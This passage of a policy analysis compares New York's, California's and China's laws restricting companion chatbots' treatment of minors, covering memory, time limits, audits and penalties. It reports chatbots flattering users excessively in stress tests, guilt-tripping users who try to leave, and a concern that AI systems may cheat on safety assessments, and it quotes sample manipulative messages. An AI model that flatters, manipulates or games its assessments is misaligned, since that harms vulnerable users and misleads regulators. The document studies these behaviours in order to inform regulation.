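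Memory is harder to replace. A tutoring chatbot can use it as a good teacher would, to recall that a student struggled with fractions last week. The act allows this only if trouble with fractions is not "personal to the user", a phrase it doesn't define. If the student had said that maths tests make her panic, that would concern her mental health, and the chatbot could not use it. An operator that cannot reliably tell these kinds of information apart will probably turn off memory for minors altogether.

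A tutoring company might avoid the problem by getting the information from her teacher, because the rule covers only information acquired from the user. That would not help with a chatbot she uses at home. If she mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe on Thursday, the chatbot is not allowed to take the allergy into account. The act makes no exception for safety or for users who ask the chatbot to remember.

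Role-play for schoolwork also seems to be unlawful. A chatbot that plays a waiter so that a student can practise ordering in Spanish suggests that it is a fictional human being, and so does one that answers questions as Abraham Lincoln. The chatbot could write out a dialogue for the student to read instead, but that is less useful practice. The rule's drafters do not seem to have considered such uses, and the attorney general is unlikely to sue over them, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

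The rule on unprompted questions creates a more serious difficulty. If a minor writes that she can't see the point of anything, the chatbot may lawfully ask how she feels, because the question responds directly to what she said. But if her messages only become shorter and stranger while she asks about algebra, it may be unlawful for the chatbot to ask whether she is all right. The 2025 law still requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but only if the chatbot meets that law's narrower definition and the user has expressed suicidal thoughts.

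### The dispute over its breadth

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) dates the Business Council's memo to 9 May, a few weeks before the bill passed. Some of the memo's objections no longer apply, because the final act lets chatbots say "I", leaves enforcement to the attorney general and no longer names developers as responsible parties. The Council also wanted the state to see how the 2025 law worked before passing another, and companies to have a chance to correct a violation before being penalized, which the act does not give them.

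The bill lets minors use any chatbot that lacks the twelve features, so the memo's central claim, that it would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, is wrong as a reading of the text. But developers may not be able to remove those features completely from current models. In ImpactBench's stress tests, models flattered users excessively more often than not, and no operator could promise that its chatbot would never do so. A company facing a $25,000 penalty for each lapse might shut out minors in New York, along with adults who won't take an age check. The Council expects poorer students to lose most, because they are more likely to use a chatbot in place of a private tutor.

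Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, made the narrower criticism to LaCasse that it was "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her criticism is fair for the rules on flattery, opinions and personal matters, but much less so for those on claimed emotions or sexual content. She contrasted the act with California's approach, which relies more on risk assessments and audits. The act's undefined terms also expose it to the kind of vagueness challenge that blocked California's restrictions on dark patterns, though the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York.

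Supporters mostly point to deaths linked to chatbot use. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Kristen Gonzalez, cited Adam Raine's case when the Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Such deaths are good reasons for the rules on self-harm and secrecy, but they don't by themselves justify a ban on opinions or memory.

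The better argument for the other rules is about dependence. Gonzalez developed the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, and the state's NAACP conference supported it when she introduced it. The conference's technology chair praised chatbots as learning aids but warned that without boundaries they could create dependency, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calling the result "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

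The experiments offer some support for the act's breadth. Nobody has established which part of a relationship-seeking style increases attachment, so a law that removed only declarations of love might achieve little. New York's act removes nearly the whole style. The memory rule has less support, since memory mostly had no effect when Kirk and colleagues tested it separately. The rule is easier to defend as a privacy measure, but it limits how information is used without limiting its storage, as a privacy measure would.

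### Lawsuits and the start date

As of early December 2026, there was no known lawsuit against S9051B and there were no known draft rules under it. NetChoice has sued New York over two related laws. On 13 November it challenged a requirement that websites show state-written warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes this requirement as making websites the state's mouthpieces. A similar argument would be weak against S9051B, which restricts what chatbots output but doesn't prescribe any message.

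NetChoice's suit of 23 November matters more, because it seeks to block the SAFE for Kids Act, whose age-check rules S9051B borrows. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports the group's argument that the law burdens the privacy of adults who want to keep personalised feeds. If NetChoice wins, chatbot operators would probably still have to check ages, because S9051B has its own interim standard for when those rules are not in effect. But a ruling that age checks burden adults' speech too heavily would give a chatbot company a useful precedent.

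The start date may also change. The act's text gives 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June, and noted that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it early the next year, and record the agreement in such a memo. Companies preparing for January therefore can't be sure the text is final.

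## California's limits and audits for children's chatbots

California regulates much of the same behaviour as New York, but mainly by requiring operators to assess risks, take reasonable precautions and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. It was one of 13 child-safety laws Newsom signed that day, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

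### SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064

California already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced with other bills on 13 October 2025. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs, but excludes customer-service bots, video game characters and some other products. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025), who wrote the bill, said that SB 243 deliberately included general-purpose models such as ChatGPT because people regularly use them as companions.

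The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, summarises operators' duties under the 2025 law. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

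SB 243 did not address chatbots flattering users, claiming to have feelings or guilt-tripping them. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the bill "basically a Nothing Burger" after the industry lobbied to weaken it.

Common Sense Media had sponsored a much stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, and parents could have sued, according to Kelley Drye (2025).

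Newsom vetoed AB 1064, warning that it might unintentionally cause "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". Bauer-Kahan blamed the technology industry's lobbying (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Both explanations could be true, but Newsom's objection was serious. A language model can produce almost any text. Even a million tests could not show that a chatbot was incapable of encouraging self-harm, so a cautious company would probably have excluded minors.

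In the veto message, the governor asked legislators to build on SB 243 instead. This explains the main change in SB 1119, which bases an operator's liability mostly on what it did to prevent harm and much less on what its chatbot could say.

SB 1119 builds on the framework of a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed together in early 2026. Other advocates objected to a company writing its own rules, and Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". The sponsors halted the campaign so that the legislature could act.

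### Which operators and users SB 1119 covers

SB 1119 (CalMatters, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it also covers general-purpose assistants. The act exempts chatbots that universities provide only for education and those that organisations provide only to their staff.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe the basic choice as determining every user's age or protecting everyone as a minor. In practice, an operator has three options:

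- **Check ages and admit minors.** The operator uses the age signal that California will require from phones and computers. If it can't, it relies on the age determination required by the state's law on addictive feeds. The rest of the act then applies to its users under 18.
- **Check ages and exclude minors.** The operator must publish an outline of how it checks ages, but it escapes nearly all the other duties.
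- **Treat everyone as a minor.** The operator need not check ages, but adults get the children's version too. They can change its default settings only if the operator actually knows that they are adults.

Many companion apps will probably exclude minors to avoid the audits and the limits on what their chatbots say. But nobody verifies the age the signal is based on, so a 13-year-old who gave a false age could get the full adult version of an app that has never had to assess its risks to children.

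SB 1119 may also leave a gap in protections for minors in early 2027. It deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users known to be minors, apparently from January, when ordinary Californian statutes take effect, but the replacement duties don't start until July. Unless another law fills the gap, the three-hour break reminders will be optional for those six months.

### Four harms and a risk assessment

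The act is built around four "covered harms" that a child's use of a chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy rights
- discrimination that breaks state or federal law

Emotional dependence is not on the list, so it counts only if it amounts to severe psychological harm. The "reasonable child" standard may also exclude some of the children most at risk, because an operator could argue that losing a chatbot friend would not have badly hurt a reasonable child. New York's act, by contrast, expressly protects credulous minors.

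A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this definition nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the definition was too weak and opposed the bill in April. It argued that California should protect children from more than severe harm, and that any adequate law must prohibit companies from emotionally manipulating children into coming back.

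From July 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess these harms before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of its tests and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice. This requirement is sensible because companies can train their models to do well on those benchmarks.

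The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would probably have counted as a substantial modification under SB 1119. OpenAI would have had to record how it had tested for severe psychological harm, which might have revealed that it had no test for sycophancy. But SB 1119 doesn't specifically require a sycophancy test, and it doesn't require operators to publish their assessments.

An operator must reasonably mitigate the risks that its assessment identifies. The June draft covered any reasonably foreseeable risk, whether or not the company had found it. The final wording gives companies a reason to search less thoroughly for risks, although they may still be liable under other laws. The Children's Advocacy Institute raised a separate concern that AI systems may cheat on the assessments. ImpactBench could not rule this out in its own tests.

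### Settings that only a parent can change

For minors, four settings apply by default:

- Persistent memory is off.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session can last no more than one hour.
- Total chatting time is limited to two hours a day across all of one operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A common weakness of parental controls is that many parents never turn them on. Under SB 1119, the protections stay on even if a parent does nothing or a teenager refuses to link her account. Operators must also actively promote the controls to parents, and parents must be able to block access completely for children under 16.

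The memory rule is more flexible than New York's. It lets a chatbot use information that is necessary for a child's safety or that sets the child's preferences, including educational settings. A chatbot could probably take a girl's nut allergy into account in a later session, which New York's act would forbid. An operator can also store old conversations so that 16- and 17-year-olds can continue them, as long as it does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile. The rule is confusingly drafted, but it seems to allow memory by default at these ages if the operator has effective safeguards, such as controls on returning to risky topics.

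TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the time limits were too rigid for general-purpose assistants. A 17-year-old who works on an essay with ChatGPT all afternoon could reach the two-hour limit without showing any sign of dependence. Her parents could raise the limit only if they had linked an account, so the rule is hardest on teenagers whose parents aren't involved.

The limits will probably affect few teenagers, judging by OpenAI's figure for their average use of ChatGPT. The heaviest users will be among those affected, but they could switch to another company's chatbot once their two hours were up. No trial of chatbot use has tested a daily limit, so the choice of one and two hours is based on judgement.

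### Behaviour that operators must try to prevent

The act lists 14 kinds of behaviour that an operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when its chatbot talks to minors. Several concern sexual material, self-harm, medical diagnosis and advertising. These are the ones closest to manipulation and dependence:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often
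- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
- asking for gifts or purchases as if they were necessary to maintain the relationship
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in her
- claiming to understand her because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context
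- discouraging her from telling a professional or suitable adult about health or safety concerns
- encouraging her to get round parental controls or hide her use

In California, a single flattering message to a minor is only evidence that the operator's precautions were inadequate, while in New York the message itself may break the law. California's standard is more realistic about current technology but harder to enforce, since a prosecutor has to show what a reasonable operator would have done.

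SB 1119 does not define "reasonable measures". A court would probably look at what the operator's own tests had found and how well its competitors did. A company could cite the poor results on flattery in ImpactBench to argue that nobody has solved the problem, but a prosecutor could point to a rival whose model did much better.

The list also allows more ordinary help than New York's does. It forbids praise only if it is disproportionate, so a chatbot tutor can highly praise a very good essay. The act does not forbid personal opinions, and it probably allows a chatbot to play a waiter so that a student can practise her Spanish. The clause on breaks may also cover hints about something the user will miss by leaving, which New York's act seems not to cover. This tactic kept people longest in the farewell experiments.

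SB 1119 still allows a chatbot to joke, chat about itself and call itself a child's friend, as long as it does not claim emotions or a special understanding of the child. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot. SB 1119 mostly targets more extreme behaviour, so it may leave much of what creates attachment unregulated.

### A narrow rule on dark patterns

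SB 1119 defines a dark pattern in almost the same way as California's privacy law, but refers to a "design choice" instead of a user interface. This broader wording could easily cover a chatbot trained to make people feel guilty for leaving.

But the act forbids dark patterns only in interfaces for the safety features and controls it requires. For example, an operator may not hide the time limit in a submenu. A manipulative conversation falls under the list of behaviours instead.

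The June draft had a broader ban on designs likely to interfere with a child's autonomy. The narrower rule is probably easier to defend in court, because the Ninth Circuit found the wording of California's earlier restrictions on dark patterns too vague.

### Independent audits

An operator that admits minors must have an outside auditor examine its compliance by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later. It must then have an audit every two years, plus an extra one before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children.

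The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed suitable policies, what it did about the risks it found, and how it tested whether those measures worked. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot directly, so an audit could confirm that an operator has a good procedure for reducing flattery without measuring how often its chatbot flatters children.

| Who | What they see |
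|---|---|
| The auditor | All the documents reasonably necessary for the audit, subject to the operator's security rules |
| The attorney general | A summary from the operator within 30 business days, and the full report on request "for cause", with some redactions |
| The public | A high-level summary on the operator's website within 90 days |

The operator writes both summaries, so parents could get a rather vague account of an unfavourable finding. One of the operator's officers must confirm that the summary for the attorney general is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.

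The act contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on whether a related bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. If it doesn't, the version that applies adds its own requirements for auditors' independence and competence.

Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This addresses much of the concern raised by American Innovators Network, which represents startups, that audits would cost small companies disproportionately. But it probably also exempts most dedicated companion apps. In the study JCOTS cites on adolescent health crises, companion chatbots did much worse than general-purpose assistants, so the exemption may delay outside audits for the products that most need them.

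Another industry group, the Civil Justice Association of California, argued that audits do not suit this problem. It said that academics who have spent their careers studying how technology affects minors have not reached clear conclusions, so an auditing firm could hardly do so. This is a good argument against asking auditors to certify that a chatbot is harmless, but a weaker one against the final act, under which auditors mostly check whether a company has done what it said it would.

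### Penalties and lawsuits

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. They do not have to prove that anyone was harmed. If a company negligently failed to limit sessions for 100,000 children, the maximum penalty for that one failure would be $500 million.

Families can also sue, which New York's act does not allow. They can do so only if a child suffered actual harm because the operator broke its duties on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or the listed behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family would still have to prove causation, the hardest part of cases such as Garcia's, but would no longer have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product or that its maker owed a duty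 of care.

Bereaved families would also have better evidence. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

### How the bill changed in August

Legislators rewrote the bill twice in its last month. The main changes were these:

| | June draft | 17 August draft | Final text, 28 August |
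|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | None | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm | None |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No excessive, disproportionate praise | Same |
| Expressing emotional attachment | Not mentioned | Prevent it | Removed, but the ban on claiming sentience now also covers emotion |
| Default for past conversations | Delete them within 48 hours | No memory, and no processing of the child's personal information | No memory, with looser rules from age 16 |
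| Default for notifications | Off at night and in school hours | Off | Off |
| First audit | 180 days after the attorney general makes rules | By July 2027 | By January 2029, or 2032 for smaller operators |
| Each prohibited output is a separate violation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Punitive damages | For prosecutors and families | For families | None |

The first rewrite made the bill more like New York's. In July the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective had offered to support it if it borrowed from the New York bill. A teachers' union wanted an explicit ban on simulating affection or friendship. The committee's analysis suggested aligning the two bills. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked legislators to replace "excessively sycophantic" with specific, identifiable conduct. The August list partly met both requests.

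The second rewrite mostly favoured operators. The loss of the general duty is significant because it would have covered manipulative tactics the drafters had not thought of. Unlike New York's act, this one does not let the attorney general add to the list.

Legislators also weakened the rule on warning parents. The previous draft required an operator to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if it knew, or should have known, that a child was having conversations about suicide or self-harm. The rule in the final act applies only when the operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat, and the operator can then connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of telling a parent. The act would not guarantee a warning to a family like the Raines, who allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages.

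A late change to the act improved privacy. The earlier draft would have required operators to keep every child's conversations for as long as the chatbot was available plus ten years, which would have created an enormous archive of private material. The final act requires them to keep only conversations connected with serious self-harm.

On 28 August, the day of the last amendments, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed, but that it was unclear whether he had influenced the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly in the previous week. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before the last amendments and already had parental controls, so it was better prepared for the law than many smaller rivals.

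The Assembly passed the bill 69 to 4 on 31 August, and the Senate unanimously approved the amended version. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, called it the most comprehensive protections in the United States for children who use chatbots. That is a fair description of the bill's procedures, but New York's later act restricts more of what a chatbot may say.

### The test conversation under SB 1119

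Suppose the 15-year-old in the test conversation lives in California in late 2027, her phone reports her true age, and no parent has changed the settings.

| Message | How the act deals with it | How clear the case is |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been thinking about you." | Off by default, as a push notification | Very clear |
| Raising what she confided two days ago | Off by default, as persistent memory | Very clear, unless the chatbot needs the information to keep her safe |
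| "You're the wisest person I know." | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise | Fairly clear |
| "No one understands you like I do." | Reasonable measures against claiming special understanding | Fairly clear, although it only implies a special relationship |
| "Leaving already? I'll be sad without you." | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks and claiming emotion | Very clear |
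| "Subscribe so I don't forget you." | Reasonable measures against purchases framed as keeping the relationship | Very clear |

The first two messages should never reach the girl, and one screenshot of either would be good evidence of a violation. If her mother turned on memory and notifications, the chatbot could lawfully bring up what the girl had confided. "I've been thinking about you" would still be risky because it comes close to a claim of consciousness.

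For the other four messages, a prosecutor would need more than a screenshot, such as internal tests showing that the chatbot often pleaded with children to stay and that the company had done little about it. If the girl had lost only an hour's sleep, her parents could not sue, but the prosecutor could still seek a penalty.

### Remaining objections

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to cover all users. Adults who pass an age check get little from either Californian law beyond SB 243's notice and crisis protocol, even though the trials that found attachment to relationship-seeking chatbots studied adults. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked for a ban on training models on children's conversations. The final act partly meets this request by forbidding the sale of a child's personal information and limiting other uses mainly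 to what is necessary to provide the service, keep users safe or comply with the law. A company could still argue that such training is necessary to maintain its product.

Industry groups also objected on free speech grounds. American Innovators Network argued that the June draft's wording on sycophancy was so vague that it would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill mostly restricts "abhorrent content" that would probably make a human adult liable if he said it to a child. This is true of sexual messages and encouragement to self-harm, but an adult would not be liable for flattering a child.

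The committee's staff also argued that an AI system operating on its own has no right to free speech. No higher court has decided this, and users have their own right to receive speech. The rule on praise is probably the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because it depends on what the chatbot wrote, while the memory setting and time limits do not. The notification default is less secure than those two because a federal judge has blocked California's limits on social media notifications. If a court struck down any of these rules, the act's severability clause would keep the rest in force.

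## China's rules on emotional AI services

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic (human-like) AI interactive services restrict chatbots that make adults or children emotionally dependent. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. In New York and California, by contrast, most of the limits on flattery and guilt trips no longer apply once a user has shown that she is an adult.

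### Which services count

The Measures apply to services that use AI to simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public sustained emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The Measures probably don't reach providers based abroad, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

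The exclusion depends on what a service does, so a homework tool that asks a girl every evening about her parents' divorce could lose the exclusion. But the Measures don't define "sustained". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, called it the key word in an interview for Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). She also said that companies have no measurable standard for determining when they have induced addiction.

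Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the Measures were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the software recognises the user's emotions, adjusts its replies to them, and replies in a structured, empathetic style. Many general-purpose assistants would probably meet this test whenever a user was upset. The test doesn't specify how long the interaction must last.

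### Duties towards all users

Article 8 contains the main ban on inducing dependence, but its translations differ on what would violate it. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) lists over-catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, and harming real relationships as alternatives, so any one of them would break the rule. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), describes a sequence in which the provider over-caters to a user, which makes her dependent and damages her relationships. On that reading, a regulator would need evidence about her friendships, which chat logs rarely contain.

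The same article forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights and interests. Article 10 forbids providers to make addiction, control of users' psychology or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Other duties are more specific:

- **Notices.** Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of excessive dependence.
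- **Time.** After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time. She can then carry on.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not hold her back by continuing the conversation.
- **Emergencies.** If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must calm her and encourage her to seek help. If her life is in danger or she faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact.
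- **Data.** Users can copy and delete their chats. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them.

The rule on leaving is the clearest of these. A guilt trip would break it, and so would a reply such as "Before you go, there's one more thing."

The emergency rule limits adults' control over who learns that they are in crisis. A woman who can't tell her family she is suicidal may tell a chatbot instead, and the provider must then contact whoever she named when she registered. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, says in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that how to balance users' autonomy with their protection remains a key question.

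### Extra duties towards minors

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship, even with a parent's consent. It is unclear whether this ban covers a devoted virtual best friend. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Providers also may not generate content for minors that could harm their physical or mental health, a rule broad enough to cover much manipulation.

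Each service must have a minors' mode, with options for time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors, switch them to this mode and let users complain if they think the provider has made a mistake.

The Measures also require extra guidance and risk warnings for elderly users. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the use of age as the only criterion for identifying vulnerable people and want the law to consider mental condition as well. This would identify vulnerable users more accurately, since a depressed 30-year-old may be at more risk than a contented 70-year-old, but it would require providers to learn about users' mental health.

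### Safety assessments, app stores and fines

A provider must assess its service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator in any of these cases:

- it launches a human-like service or adds related features
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may threaten national security or the public interest

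Every new service needs an assessment regardless of how many users it has, so the user thresholds probably matter most for services that were already running or have grown quickly. The assessment covers emergencies, time spent, users' ages, protection of minors and complaints. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category, although figures on time spent may give some indication of it.

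App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This gives regulators a quick way to act against a small app.

The fines are low. If no other law sets a penalty, authorities can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan. New York can seek almost as much for a single violation. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so an order to stop the service would hurt the company much more than a fine.

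### Political control in the same rules

Article 8 first prohibits human-like services from generating content that incites subversion of the state, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that reject the Communist Party's version. Training data must also conform to socialist core values.

The same agency checks how an app treats suicidal users and whether it follows the party line. Providers must keep logs and cooperate with inspections, and they may not give users' chats to third parties unless other laws provide otherwise. People tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, so software that detects distress in those chats could also be used to detect dissent. Another country could adopt the rule on leaving or the ban on virtual partners for children without the political checks or the rules on logs, inspections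 and data sharing.

### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and invited comments for about a month.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with people | Only sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Dependence | Assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene in cases of addiction | Don't induce dependence, and show a reminder on finding signs of it |
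| A user who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider offers help, not necessarily from a human |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship at any age under 18 | No virtual partners or relatives, and consent for other services only under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Message after two hours | Take a break | Watch the time |
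| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines under the Measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The narrower scope helped makers of general-purpose assistants most. Singer and Sheehan had warned that the draft could cover nearly all public chatbots. They doubted regulators wanted this, because the consent rule for training data would have held back Chinese AI companies.

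The draft addressed dependence partly by requiring providers to look for it in each user. The final text puts more weight on not causing it. This is better for privacy and probably more realistic, since the language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested could not detect compulsive return to a chatbot. But providers must still be able to warn about excessive dependence, which they will rarely find without looking for it. The final text also narrows the safety assessment, which in the draft had to cover compliance with almost every duty, including those on dependence.

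Dropping the human takeover was probably sensible. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

### The test conversation under the Measures

The 15-year-old in the test conversation uses a general-purpose assistant, so the Measures may not apply. One chat about a quarrel would probably not count as sustained emotional interaction. But this assistant contacts her first, returns to what she confided two days ago and claims to understand her in a special way, so a regulator could reasonably decide that it has become a companion. If so, the Measures would apply to the six messages as follows.

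| Message | Most relevant rule | How clear the case is |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been thinking about you." | Inducing dependence | Weak by itself, as no rule limits notifications |
| Raising what she confided two days ago | None | Probably lawful, though she can delete the old chat |
| "You're the wisest person I know." | Over-catering | Weak unless the chatbot does it often |
| "No one understands you like I do." | Inducing dependence, harming relationships | Fairly clear, but it depends on how one reads Article 8 |
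| "Leaving already? I'll be sad without you." | Obstructing a user who leaves | Very clear, if "goodnight" counts as asking to leave |
| "Subscribe so I don't forget you." | Manipulation into an unreasonable decision | Arguable, especially if the subscription is cheap |

The case against the whole sequence is stronger than the case against most of its lines individually, because the lines together look like an attempt to make her dependent. The broad ban on content that could harm minors' mental health might also apply. If the provider identified her as a minor, it would have to switch her to the minors' mode, but at 15 she wouldn't need a guardian's consent.

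### How services have responded

Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's largest AI assistants, removed a feature that let users build tutors, assistants and companions with fixed personalities. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, Doubao announced on 3 July that it would shut the feature down on 15 July and that users couldn't recover the data in the app after 15 October. Qwen did much the same, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant. All three kept their general-purpose assistants.

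The Measures didn't require companies to remove tutors and work tools, but an unclear definition led them to do so. According to Zhang Linghan, users had created too many characters for the companies to check one by one, and a tool with an emotional memory could turn into a companion.

Some users had less than two weeks' notice before they lost a companion. China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman who cloned her boyfriend's voice after he died in a car accident in June. Four days after she finished, she learned that Doubao would delete the feature, and she felt that she had lost him again. The Measures require advance notice when a service closes but set no minimum period. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also support people who seek comfort from AI companions.

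ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app. Just Security reports that Maoxiang's minors' mode offers only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. But Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the Measures took effect, said only that the app "may" verify ages, and otherwise mostly relied on users or guardians to turn the mode on.

Smaller apps have complied unevenly. According to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), EVE and MoMood now require a name, an identity number and an emergency contact from anyone who claims to be an adult, and some apps block minors between 10pm and 6am. Southern Metropolis Daily reporters found that another app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

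Children can also get around the checks. A month after the rules began, Beijing News' *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a pupil in her last year of middle school with three adult accounts and one minor's account on a companion app. The adult accounts mostly offered her romantic plots and had no time limit. This evidence comes from journalists' tests and one child's story, so it doesn't show how common evasion is. In July, the CAC began a four-month campaign that includes checks on how minors enter and leave the restricted mode, but there are no known fines under the Measures.

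### What the video game limits achieved

Chinese children had already used adults' accounts to get round limits on video games. In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10pm and 8am. Since September 2021 they have been allowed only one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

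Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. Their records came from Unity, whose software runs many mobile games, and covered more than 7 billion hours of play on over 2 billion Chinese accounts. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week, and compared how many accounts played that much before and after the rule began.

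After the rule, heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance that any change smaller than a doubling was too small to matter, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed. A further analysis of the 2021 rule didn't change the conclusion.

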